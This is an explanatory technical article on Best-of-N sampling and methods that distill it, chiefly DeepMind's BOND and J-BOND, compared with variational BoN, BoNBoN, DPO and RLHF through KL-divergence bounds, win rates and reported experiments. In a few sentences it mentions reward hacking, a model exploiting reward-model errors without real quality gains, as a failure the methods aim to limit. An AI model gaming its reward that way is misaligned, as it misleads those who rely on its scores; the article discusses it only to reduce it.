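# How Pier Giuseppe Sessa's BOND relates to other Best-of-N and KL-regularized alignment methods

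## Best-of-N sampling and how far it moves a model

BOND (Best-of-N Distillation) is a method for fine-tuning large language models. Pier Giuseppe Sessa and 19 co-authors at Google DeepMind posted it in July 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It builds on Best-of-N sampling (BoN), a simple way to get better answers from an existing model. BoN draws N responses to the same prompt, scores each with a reward model, which is a second network trained on human preferences, and returns the one that scores highest. This works well, but every answer requires generating N responses. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) moves that extra computation into training by fine-tuning a model so that a single sample from it follows the distribution that Best-of-N would have produced.

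Best-of-N dates back to at least 2020, when *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts with N as high as 2,048. Two years later, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao reported results for WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions, in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*. Best-of-64 beat the version that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites. Even best-of-4 significantly increased human preference for the model's answers.

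Best-of-N remains common. For example, in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how to choose N when users can sample from a model but cannot see its probabilities. The need to generate N samples per answer is still the usual reason for training a model to match Best-of-N in one sample, as *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explains. Google has used BOND for this purpose. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the reinforcement learning phase for Gemma 3 relied on improved versions of BOND and of two companion methods, WARM and WARP.

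### Reward, KL divergence and the exponential tilt

All of these methods start from a reference model, written π_ref, which has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on example answers. For a fixed prompt, π_ref(y) is the probability that this model gives response y. Alignment changes the model into a new one, π, with higher reward. The usual measure of how far π has moved is the KL divergence:

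KL(π‖π_ref) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If a model keeps sampling from π_ref until the response lands in some chosen set, its KL divergence from π_ref is minus the logarithm of that set's probability under π_ref, as OpenAI's post notes. Accepting only the better half of responses gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.693 nats, and a divergence of 10 nats corresponds to accepting only about the best one in 22,000.

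A small divergence is desirable because it implies that the new model largely keeps the abilities of the old one. It also limits reward hacking, where a model gains score from the reward model's errors without a real gain in quality. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore trains the model to maximize

E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward and β is the price of each nat. This KL-regularized objective has an exact solution:

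π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(π‖π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π_β, so π_β is the solution.

This solution is the exponential tilt of the reference model. If one response's reward is two points higher than another's, the tilt multiplies its relative probability by about 7.4 at β = 1 and by about 55 at β = 0.5. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the tilt depends on the scale of the rewards. In practice, developers approximate the tilt with policy-gradient training, which repeatedly samples responses and raises the probability of those with high rewards.

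### The Best-of-N distribution

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and its distribution also has a closed form. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) derive it in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, and the derivation can be explained mostly with a picture. We assume that no two responses to the prompt have the same reward, or that a fixed order breaks any ties. In the picture, the responses lie side by side on the interval from 0 to 1, from worst on the left to best on the right, and each occupies a segment as long as its reference probability.

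The right edge of a segment, F(y), is the reward quantile of y, which is the share of reference responses that score no higher than y. The left edge, F⁻(y), is the share that score strictly lower, and the segment's width is π_ref(y).

Sampling from the reference model now amounts to drawing a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and returning the response whose segment contains it. Best-of-N makes N such draws. Because the segments run from worst to best, the winning response is the one that contains the largest draw. The largest of N draws lies below a value τ only if all of them do, which has probability τ^N. The chance that it falls inside the segment of y is therefore

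π_BoN(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Beirami and colleagues give a toy model with three possible responses, whose probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. The cumulative probabilities are 0.3, 0.9 and 1. With N = 4, the probabilities of the three responses become 0.008, 0.648 and 0.344. With N = 16, the worst response has a probability close to 0, the middle one 0.185 and the best one 0.815.

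Sessa and colleagues write the same distribution as a product:

π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) · F(y)^(N−1) · Σ (F⁻(y)/F(y))^(i−1), summed over i = 1 to N

The middle factor shrinks the probability of low-ranking responses, and does so exponentially in N. The sum corrects for the chance of drawing the same response more than once. It equals 1 for the worst response, which Best-of-N returns only if all N draws produce it, and it approaches N when each response is so unlikely that F⁻(y) and F(y) nearly coincide. For a continuous distribution the correction is exactly N, which leaves

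π_BoN(y) = N · π_ref(y) · F(y)^(N−1)

A response gains density only when the multiplier N · F(y)^(N−1) exceeds 1, which happens above a quantile of about 0.63 for N = 4 and 0.83 for N = 16. A median response keeps half its density at N = 4 and about 1/2,000 of it at N = 16.

The continuous form also shows exactly when Best-of-N and the exponential tilt are the same distribution. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that they coincide only if the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a particular exponential curve. In terms of quantiles, the reward must equal a constant plus β(N−1) times the logarithm of F(y), since dividing that reward by β and exponentiating gives F(y)^(N−1) up to a constant factor. There is no reason to expect this shape from a real reward model, so the two distributions normally differ, even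 though Best-of-N comes close to the tilt in reward per nat.

### The usual KL formula is an upper bound

For years, papers that plotted Best-of-N against other methods took its KL divergence from a formula:

KL(π_BoN‖π_ref) = log N − (N−1)/N

Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula for the KL divergence between best-of-N sampling and the original model, log N − (N−1)/N, in a footnote in 2020. This is less than log N, the divergence if the best of N draws were always a sample from the top 1/N of the distribution, because the best draw often misses the top 1/N (about 37% of the time when N is large).

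In the continuous case, Best-of-N multiplies the reference density at quantile v by N·v^(N−1), so the KL divergence is exactly log N plus (N−1) times the average of log v. Since v is distributed as the largest of N uniform draws, that average is −1/N, and the KL divergence is log N − (N−1)/N.

The formula is appealing because it depends only on N, so it can be computed without knowing the probabilities or quantiles of the model's responses. But the calculation treats responses as a continuum. Hilton and Gao required that the distribution "has no point masses", meaning that no single response has a probability above zero. No language model satisfies this condition, because it builds its responses from a finite set of tokens. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is then only an upper bound on the true divergence.

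Their proof goes back to the picture of segments. Consider one response, with left edge a and right edge b. Best-of-N gives it probability b^N − a^N, where the reference model gave it b − a, so its true contribution to the KL divergence is

(b^N − a^N) · log( (b^N − a^N) / (b − a) )

The continuous calculation instead integrates N·v^(N−1) · log(N·v^(N−1)) from a to b. This counts an upward slope in density across the segment, even though every point in the segment represents the same response. The integral therefore exceeds the response's actual contribution by b^N − a^N times the KL divergence between the sloping density and a flat one on the same segment. Since a KL divergence is never negative, no response contributes more than its integral. The integrals over all segments sum to log N − (N−1)/N.

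The maximum total excess depends on how often the reference model repeats a response. Beirami and colleagues bound the excess by 2N(N−1) times the probability that two independent draws give the same response, so it is at most 2N(N−1)δ if no response has probability above δ. This bound can be very small for long answers. For example, a 100-token answer in which each token has probability 0.9 has a total probability of about 0.000027. If no answer to the prompt is likelier than that, the formula overshoots by at most 0.013 nats at N = 16. At N = 128 the bound rises to 0.86 nats, although the actual excess may be much smaller.

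The formula fails when one good response is likely. In the simplest example from Beirami and colleagues there are two possible responses, each with probability 1/2, and one is better than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse one only if all N draws produce it, which happens with probability 2^(−N). The true divergence is

log 2 − h(2^(−N)), where h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p)

At N = 4, the true KL divergence is 0.459 nats, while the formula gives 0.636. At N = 16, the true value is 0.693 and the formula gives 1.835. A model that always chose the better response would be log 2 = 0.693 nats from the reference model, so Best-of-N can't move further than that, however large N is, even though the formula grows without limit.

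The same thing happens whenever N is large compared with 1/ε, where ε is the reference probability of the highest-scoring response. Best-of-N then almost always returns that response, its divergence levels off near log(1/ε), and the gap grows roughly as log(Nε). Beirami and colleagues also tested a real model, Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, on four hand-picked prompts. For "What is the capital of France?" the formula was already loose at N of about 20. One run used the model's own log-likelihood as the reward, and a second rewarded shorter answers, so the results illustrate what happens with predictable answers but don't measure the error in a typical alignment experiment.

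They propose a replacement that uses the reference probability, ε_N, of the response that Best-of-N actually returns:

(1−ε_N)^N · [ log N + (N−1) log(1−ε_N) − (N−1)/N ] + [ 1 − (1−ε_N)^N ] · log( [ 1 − (1−ε_N)^N ] / ε_N )

In the two-response example, the estimator gives 0.499 at N = 4, closer to the true 0.459 than the old formula is, and 0.693 at N = 16. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimator's average never falls below the true divergence. They have no proof, but tens of thousands of randomly generated tests support the conjecture. Unlike the old formula, the estimator requires the model's probabilities, so it can't be used in the sample-only setting that Schweisthal and colleagues study.

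### Win rates, and why published curves understate Best-of-N

The other axis of a typical comparison is the win rate, the probability that a response from the new model scores higher than one from the reference model, with ties counting half. If we draw N+1 responses from the reference model, give N of them to Best-of-N and keep one as the opponent, each is equally likely to score highest, so without ties Best-of-N wins with probability N/(N+1). Ties from repeated responses can only lower this win rate, and Beirami and colleagues show that they lower it by at most (N−1)δ/2. In the two-response example, the win rate can never exceed 0.75, because even a model that always gives the better response ties with the reference model half the time.

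| N | KL upper bound (nats) | Win-rate upper bound | True KL, two-response example | True win rate, two-response example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.667 | 0.131 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.459 | 0.719 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.941 | 0.693 | 0.750 |
| 128 | 3.860 | 0.992 | 0.693 | 0.750 |

Both bounds are nearly exact when responses rarely repeat. In that case, the table shows that returns diminish quickly. Going from 16 samples to 128 adds about two nats but only five percentage points of win rate.

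Researchers usually compare alignment methods by plotting reward or win rate against KL divergence. For Best-of-N, they measure reward or win rate by scoring responses, but often calculate the divergence from the formula. The formula never underestimates the divergence and often overestimates it, so the plot can place Best-of-N too far to the right and make its divergence look larger than it is. In the two-response example, a plot would place N = 16 at 1.835 nats instead of 0.693, with the same win rate. If half the prompts in a test set were like that and the other half drew long, varied answers, the average divergence would be about 1.26 nats, but the plot would still show 1.835.

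The best-known curves of this kind come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who took N up to 60,000, or about 10 nats by the formula. They found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than Best-of-N. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that, at equal average reward, their models trained with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, were further from the starting model than Best-of-N was. Correcting the formula can only widen that difference. The correction is probably small for open-ended instructions at modest N. At N = 60,000 it begins to matter for any prompt whose best response has a probability above roughly 1 in 60,000 under the reference model, which must include many questions with short answers.

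The correction applies to Best-of-N sampling itself. A model trained to imitate Best-of-N, as in BOND, assigns its own probabilities to responses, so its KL divergence must be calculated from those probabilities.

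## How BOND, variational BoN, BoNBoN and DPO differ

BOND, variational BoN and BoNBoN train a model toward the Best-of-N distribution, while DPO trains it toward the exponential tilt of the reward. The Best-of-N distribution is also an exponential tilt, but of a different reward.

### Best-of-N as an exact RLHF optimum

The product formula for Best-of-N multiplies π_ref(y) by F(y)^(N−1) and by a correction for repeated draws, which we can call C(y) and which lies between 1 and N. Writing both factors as one exponential gives

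π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( (N−1) · [ log F(y) + log C(y)/(N−1) ] )

This has the form of the exponential tilt, π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The reward is the expression in square brackets, β is 1/(N−1), and Z is 1 because the Best-of-N probabilities already sum to one. As Sessa and colleagues showed, Best-of-N is therefore the exact optimum of KL-regularized RLHF when the reward is

r_BOND(y) = log F(y) + log C(y)/(N−1)

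Apart from the correction, this is the log of the reward quantile. N sets β, the penalty per nat of KL divergence, which is 1 at N = 2, 0.067 at N = 16 and 0.008 at N = 128.

The calculation that proved the tilt optimal for a general reward now gives

E_π[r_BOND(y)] − KL(π‖π_ref)/(N−1) = −KL(π‖π_BoN)/(N−1)

Maximizing the left-hand side is ordinary RLHF with an unusual reward, and it also maximizes the right-hand side, which brings π as close as possible to Best-of-N in backward KL. A developer can therefore distill Best-of-N with standard policy-gradient code if the code can estimate quantiles.

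The correction term C(y) never exceeds (log N)/(N − 1), which is 0.18 at N = 16. It has almost no effect when responses rarely repeat, because it is then nearly constant and adding a constant to a reward changes nothing. It matters for short, predictable answers. In the toy model with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, Best-of-4 returns the best response 34% of the time, but tilting by the log quantile alone would reduce that to 18%. Sessa and colleagues drop the term in practice because it made little difference in their experiments.

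The logarithm penalizes bad responses heavily. Moving from the median to the top of the ranking adds 0.69, while falling from the median to the bottom 1% subtracts 3.9. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this shape and the reliance on ranks together make reward hacking less likely.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, state that Best-of-N is not the optimal distribution for the RLHF objective. This is consistent with the equivalence because they mean the objective with the reward model's raw score, for which the match is usually only approximate. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that, under strong assumptions, Best-of-N resembles a tilt by the raw reward, with β proportional to the spread of the rewards and falling roughly as 1/√(2 log N).

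### Forward KL, backward KL and the Jeffreys divergence

To train a model toward Best-of-N, a developer has to choose how to measure the remaining distance. Forward KL is the simplest choice:

KL(π_BoN‖π) = the average, over responses y drawn from Best-of-N, of log π_BoN(y) − log π(y)

Only log π(y) depends on the model being trained, so minimizing forward KL means raising the probability of Best-of-N samples. This is supervised fine-tuning on Best-of-N samples instead of human-written answers. Sessa and colleagues classify two earlier methods this way: Hanze Dong and colleagues' RAFT and part of the training of Meta's Llama 2. The approach needs neither quantiles nor reinforcement learning, but each training example requires generating N samples.

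Backward KL averages over the trained model's own responses instead:

KL(π‖π_BoN) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log π(y) − log π_BoN(y)

Forward and backward KL can differ sharply. Suppose the target gives almost half its probability to each of two good responses and one millionth to a bad one. A model that always gives the same good response has a backward KL of 0.69 nats, but its forward KL is infinite because it never produces the other good response. A model that gives all three responses equal probability has a forward KL of 0.41 nats and a backward KL of about 4 nats. Training on forward KL alone can therefore leave a model that gives bad responses too often, and training on backward KL alone can make its responses less varied.

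Variational BoN, which Amini and colleagues developed at ETH Zürich, uses backward KL alone. The model generates a response to each prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO updates the model using the response's estimated log-probability under Best-of-N as the reward, plus a bonus for variety. Amini and colleagues also derive a simpler objective that never exceeds the exact one:

(N−1) · E_π[log F⁻(y)] − KL(π‖π_ref)

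The variational BoN objective is the RLHF objective with β = 1/(N−1) and log F⁻ as the reward, where F⁻ is the share of the reference model's responses that score strictly lower. For the worst response, F⁻ is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so an implementation needs smoothing. Amini and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the estimated values in their summarization experiment.

Variational BoN estimates the quantiles before training by drawing M responses per prompt from the reference model and scoring them. Raising N requires no more samples, because the estimates don't depend on N. On 5,000 prompts for movie reviews, a statistical test found no difference for any prompt between quantile estimates from 250 samples and from 600. With M = 32, this preparation took ten minutes on one GPU. Sessa and colleagues object that it becomes prohibitive with millions of prompts.

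BOND minimizes the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted average of both directions:

(1−w) · KL(π_BoN‖π) + w · KL(π‖π_BoN)

BOND's objective reduces to supervised training on Best-of-N samples when w = 0 and to the variational BoN objective when w = 1. Sessa and colleagues generally use w = 0.5, so each update combines a supervised step on Best-of-N samples with a policy-gradient step on the model's own samples. BOND and variational BoN share a target, but their losses coincide only at w = 1, although Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) call the two methods equivalent in *Faster WIND*.

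In its basic form, BOND estimates quantiles during training, using 16 reference samples per prompt in the summarization experiments. Sessa and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict a response's quantile from its text, using one reference sample per prompt at each step, and got very similar results.

### Repeated Best-of-2 and the J-BOND procedure

Distilling Best-of-N with a large fixed N can lead to reward hacking, requires a lot of compute for each Best-of-N sample, and turns small errors in the estimated quantiles into large errors in the target. If a response's true quantile is 0.90 and the estimate is 0.95, the factor F(y)^(N−1) is about 6% too high at N = 2, but about 960 times its true value at N = 128.

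BOND avoids sampling with a large N by applying Best-of-N repeatedly with a small N. Best-of-2 squares every quantile, so a response with quantile F(y) in the reference model has quantile F(y)² among Best-of-2 outputs. Applying Best-of-2 to those outputs squares the quantile again, giving F(y)^4, and seven rounds give F(y)^128. The same rule holds for F⁻(y), the quantile excluding y itself. The probability of y after seven rounds is therefore F(y)^128 − F⁻(y)^128, which is exactly its probability under Best-of-128.

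The equality holds only if every round matches its target exactly. A real model approximates each target, and its errors carry over into the next round. Small steps can also take the model far from the original reference model. When responses rarely repeat, each round's model is 0.193 nats from the previous one, but Best-of-128 is 3.86 nats from the reference, almost three times the sum of the seven steps.

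J-BOND is the practical version of this idea. It keeps an anchor, a slowly updated copy of the trained model that starts out as the reference model. Each training step works as follows:

1. For each prompt, the trained model generates one response and the anchor generates two. The reward model scores all three.
2. For the forward KL part, a supervised update raises the probability of the better anchor response.
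3. For the backward KL part, the trained model's response earns −log 16, or about −2.77, if it scores lower than both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm subtracts log(π(y)/π_anchor(y)) from this reward and makes a policy-gradient update. The log ratio has a coefficient of 1 because β = 1/(N−1) = 1 for Best-of-2.
4. An optional penalty, with weight γ, keeps the trained model closer to the anchor. (The published pseudocode gives this term the wrong sign, but the stated objective is correct.)
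5. The anchor's weights move a small fraction η of the way toward the trained model's weights.

The penalty in step 3 replaces the log quantile, which two samples cannot estimate well. The estimated quantile could only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the log of 0 is minus infinity. Sessa and colleagues chose the penalty so that its expected value equals the log quantile for a median response. Both anchor responses beat a response of quantile q with probability (1−q)², which is 1/4 at the median, so the expected penalty there is −(log 16)/4 = −log 2, which is the log of 0.5.

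The expected reward matches the log quantile less closely away from the median. At a quantile of 0.1 they are −2.25 and −2.30, but at 0.01 they are −2.72 and −4.61. J-BOND therefore penalizes the very worst responses much less than the exact Best-of-2 objective would. Sessa and colleagues also tried rewarding responses that beat only one of the two anchor samples, and saw no gain.

No term in J-BOND pulls the model back toward the original reference model, since both KL terms refer to the anchor. The length of training, η and γ determine how far the model moves. Yang and colleagues studied what happens if exact Best-of-N rounds continue forever. Without any pull toward the reference model, the process converges to a model that gives only top-scoring responses. If each round also mixes in some of the reference model, at suitable rates, the process settles at

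π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · F_π(y)^(1/β)

where F_π(y) is the quantile of y among the final model's own responses and β depends on the mixing rates. This is again a tilt by the log quantile, but the comparison is with the final model instead of the reference model. A developer who uses J-BOND without such mixing has to decide when to stop.

Sessa and colleagues connect this loop to iterated amplification, an alignment proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues. It uses extra computation to improve a model's answers, trains the model to give the improved answers directly, and repeats. In BOND, this computation goes into generating several responses and comparing their scores. The analogy is limited because the same reward model scores the responses in every round, while Christiano's proposal also aims to strengthen the supervision by having people work with copies of the model on questions they could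 not answer alone.

### DPO and BoNBoN

DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains on pairs of responses in which annotators preferred one, y_w, to the other, y_l. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of this preference is σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)). Solving the exponential tilt for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The unknown Z cancels when we subtract one response's reward from the other's, which leaves a loss that needs only the probabilities of the two models:

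−log σ( β · [ log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ] )

Standard DPO trains offline on existing preference pairs, without a separate reward model or new samples. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, DPO's optimal policy is the reference policy exponentially tilted by the raw reward, which is also the target of standard RLHF. DPO is therefore another way to reach the RLHF optimum, rather than a way to approximate Best-of-N.

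Training DPO on labeled Best-of-N samples does not change this. A reward model always ranks the same member of a pair higher, so the DPO loss on that pair keeps falling as the expression in square brackets grows, and no finite value of the expression minimizes the loss.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, replace this open-ended loss with a fixed target. They draw n responses per prompt from the reference model and keep the best, y_b, and the worst, y_l. Their contrastive loss is a squared error, borrowed from a relative of DPO called IPO:

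( log(π(y_b)/π_ref(y_b)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) − g_n )²

The target gap g_n comes from the Best-of-n distribution itself. In the continuous case, log(π_BoN(y)/π_ref(y)) equals log n + (n−1) log F(y), so the gap between the best and worst responses is n−1 times the difference between their log quantiles. The average log of the largest of n uniform draws is −1/n, and the average log of the smallest is −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). Subtracting gives

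g_n = (n−1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1))

At n = 8, which Gui and colleagues used, the gap is 7 × 2.593 = 18.15, so the probability of the best response relative to the worst must grow by a factor of about 76 million. Amini and colleagues print the reciprocal of the gap when they describe their BoNBoN baseline, which would be 0.055 at n = 8. If their code contains the same error, they trained that baseline to leave the relative probability almost unchanged.

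The contrastive loss has a weakness: a model can reach the target gap by making both responses less likely, as long as the worst one falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. BoNBoN therefore adds supervised training on the best response:

α · (−log π(y_b)) + (1−α) · (the contrastive loss)

BoNBoN sets α to 0.005, which makes the two parts of its loss contribute about equally. It presents the lack of an explicit KL penalty as an advantage, because KL divergence is hard to estimate from a limited sample and an optimizer can exploit errors in the estimate.

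Best-of-n is the optimum of the supervised part of the loss, but the contrastive part matches it only on average, although Gui and colleagues describe it as the optimum of both. Under exact Best-of-8, a pair with quantiles 0.9 and 0.2 has a gap of 10.5, while a pair with quantiles 0.9 and 0.01 has a gap of 31.5. The squared error pushes both toward 18.15. For n = 2, the minimum of the contrastive part is similar to Best-of-2 but not the same. It multiplies the reference probability by exp(2F(y)), up to a constant, whereas Best-of-2 multiplies it by 2F(y).

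The table sets out the differences, with standard RLHF for comparison.

| Method | Target | Loss | Data needed | What controls KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularized RLHF | Exponential tilt of the raw reward | Policy gradient with a KL penalty | New samples from the trained model, with scores | β |
| RAFT, Llama 2 | Best-of-N | Forward KL | N scored samples per prompt | N and the number of rounds |
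| Variational BoN | Best-of-N | Backward KL | New samples with scores, plus M scored reference samples per prompt | N |
| J-BOND | Best-of-2 of a moving anchor | Jeffreys divergence | One new sample and two anchor samples per prompt at each step, with scores | Length of training, η and γ |
| BoNBoN | Best-of-n | Supervised loss on the best response plus squared error on the gap | The best and worst of n reference samples per prompt | n |
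| DPO | Exponential tilt of the raw reward | Logistic loss on pairs | Existing preference pairs | β |

All six methods prepare a model to answer in one sample. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, and Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, instead train a model to do well when users later apply Best-of-N to it. This objective favors varied attempts over one reliable answer.

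## Whether distilling Best-of-N gives a better trade-off than policy-gradient RLHF

The case for distilling Best-of-N instead of running policy-gradient RLHF has three premises: Best-of-N is close to the best possible target, training gets close to that target, and the gain comes from something policy-gradient RLHF lacks. Mathematical results support the first premise when the measure is win rate. There is less evidence for the second, and the third is weakened because half of BOND's loss is itself policy-gradient RLHF.

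### The best target for win rate

Gui and colleagues worked out which distribution has the highest win rate against the reference model at a given KL divergence. If there are no ties, a response with quantile F(y) beats a random reference response with probability F(y), so a model's win rate is the average quantile of its responses. Maximizing the win rate under a KL limit is therefore ordinary RLHF with the quantile as the reward, and the solution is

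π_c(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(c · F(y)) / Z

where a larger c allows more KL. Best-of-N tilts by the logarithm of the quantile instead, so it isn't exactly optimal. When responses rarely repeat, the optimal distribution has

win rate = ((c−1)e^c + 1) / (c(e^c − 1))

KL = c · (win rate) − log((e^c − 1)/c)

At N = 4, Best-of-N has a win rate of 0.800 at a KL of 0.636 nats. The optimal distribution reaches the same KL at c ≈ 4.92, where its win rate is about 0.804. The difference in win rate is largest at N = 2 (0.667 against 0.676), and by N = 16 it is only about 0.0001.

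The distributions differ more than one would guess from these win rates. At N = 4, 39% of the optimal distribution's responses come from the top tenth of the reference model's ranking, compared with 34% for Best-of-4. But about 1 in 200 of the optimal distribution's responses come from the bottom tenth, compared with 1 in 10,000 for Best-of-4. A developer who worries about rare bad answers might reasonably prefer Best-of-4.

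### The best target for average reward

Many comparisons, including the main one for BOND, plot average reward instead of win rate. By that measure, Best-of-N can at most tie with the exponential tilt of the raw reward, because the tilt by definition has the highest average reward of any distribution with the same KL.

The gap can be large. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible responses, which have reference probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. At N = 4 the comparison comes out as follows:

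| | Best-of-4 | Exponential tilt at the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the reference model (nats) | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Probability of the best response | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Probability of the worst response | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Average reward | 0.239 | 0.318 |
| Win rate | 0.723 | 0.671 |

The tilt has a third more reward than Best-of-4 but a lower win rate. Because the best response scores five times as much as the next one, the tilt returns the best response more often, though it also returns the worst one more often. The size of that gap has no effect on Best-of-N. In this example, Best-of-N doesn't get close to the optimal reward/KL curve until N is about 50, and by then it returns the best response more than 90% of the time.

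Soft Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem by drawing n responses and picking one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/λ), instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. For a fixed λ, its distribution approaches the exponential tilt as n grows, and the remaining KL divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

In theory, the gap should be smaller for long answers. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that Best-of-N and the RLHF optimum have asymptotically equal average rewards as responses get longer. Their proof assumes that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Both methods then produce responses with nearly the same mix of tokens. But N has to grow exponentially with length. A KL limit of 0.1 nats per token over 100 tokens already corresponds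 to an N of about 22,000.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar later extended the result to Markov outputs, where each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, with rewards that are sums of local terms. They prove that the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by response length, goes to zero. The total divergence could still grow, but more slowly than the length. Real reward models score an answer as a whole, so these theorems make a small gap plausible but don't guarantee one.

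With a single β, RLHF's optimal policy also moves furthest from the reference policy on prompts where rewards vary most, whereas Best-of-N moves about equally far on every prompt with varied answers. This gives RLHF a higher average reward for the same average KL. Whether that is desirable depends on whether a two-point difference in score means the same thing on every prompt.

A Best-of-N method can therefore beat policy-gradient RLHF on average reward per nat of KL only if the RLHF run fell short of its own optimum. This evidently happens, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than Best-of-N. In practice, the comparison depends on which method's training gets closer to its target.

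### BOND against REINFORCE

Sessa and colleagues first tested BOND on XSum, a news summarization task, with a small T5 model. They measured the trained model's distance from the true Best-of-N distribution for N = 4, 8 and 16. Giving forward and backward KL equal weight reduced both divergences, while training on only one did worse on the other. They also distilled Best-of-2 or Best-of-4 repeatedly, updating the anchor every 1,000 steps, and got essentially the same curve of log quantile against KL as when distilling a fixed N directly.

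The theory predicts this, since exact rounds compound into Best-of-N with a larger N. When responses rarely repeat, mixing some of the reference model into each round still produces a Best-of-N distribution, although the effective N may not be a whole number. Yang and colleagues analysed such a process in *Faster WIND*. For β above 1, it settles at an effective N of β/(β−1), which is 11 for β = 1.1. Iteration therefore doesn't worsen the trade-off, as long as each round is accurate.

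In their main comparison with policy-gradient RLHF, Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma 7B, a conversational model from Google, with J-BOND and with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm. REINFORCE used two samples per prompt, with β set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. J-BOND's average reward kept rising while its KL grew roughly linearly, and its reward/KL curve was better than all four REINFORCE curves. They also compared the trained models on benchmarks and used Gemini to score their answers against those of three other models, from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better).

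| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), % | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science), % | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics), % | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning), % | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| Judge's score against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Judge's score against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Judge's score against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |

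The GSM8K result is the most impressive, because a difference of 8.8 points is too large to be sampling noise on a test with more than a thousand questions. The judge's scores differ by only 0.01 to 0.03. Sessa and colleagues call J-BOND's advantage consistent and significant, but they give no error bars, and they report the best of several checkpoints for each method. They don't give the KL of those checkpoints, so the table doesn't compare the methods at equal KL. The table also omits the reference model's scores, so readers can't tell whether J-BOND improved the model's mathematics or REINFORCE damaged it.

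All four baseline runs use algorithms from the same family. J-BOND also generates three responses per prompt at each step, while REINFORCE generates two. Sessa and colleagues argue that J-BOND has an advantage because developers don't have to choose a regularization strength in advance. This is convenient, since a single run passes through many levels of KL, but the developer still has to choose where to stop.

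### Variational BoN and BoNBoN

Amini and colleagues compared variational BoN with PPO, DPO and BoNBoN on a task where a GPT-2 model completes film reviews and the reward is a classifier's probability that the review is positive. They trained each method at several strengths and checked which models lay on the Pareto front, meaning that no other model did better on both axes. Variational BoN models made up 50% of the front, whether the vertical axis was win rate or average reward. PPO models made up 4% by win rate and 33% by reward.

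PPO did better when measured by average reward, which fits the theory because its target is the tilt that is optimal for reward. But DPO has the same target in theory, and its share fell from 42% by win rate to 10% by reward. Shares of a front are also a crude measure because they depend on how many settings the experimenters tried and don't show how far behind the other models were. The PPO baseline used a software library's default settings, which may not have suited it.

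Amini and colleagues' second experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, is less favourable to variational BoN. They trained variational BoN with N = 100 and PPO with β = 0.05, then scored the summaries with a larger reward model that neither method had trained on. Variational BoN was clearly ahead at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, which favour the model's most likely words, but the two methods performed about equally at 0.75 and 1. Temperature 1 is the natural setting for judging the objective because it samples from the model's own distribution, unsharpened. They report win rates and rewards but not the corresponding KL, so the experiment can't show which method has the better trade-off.

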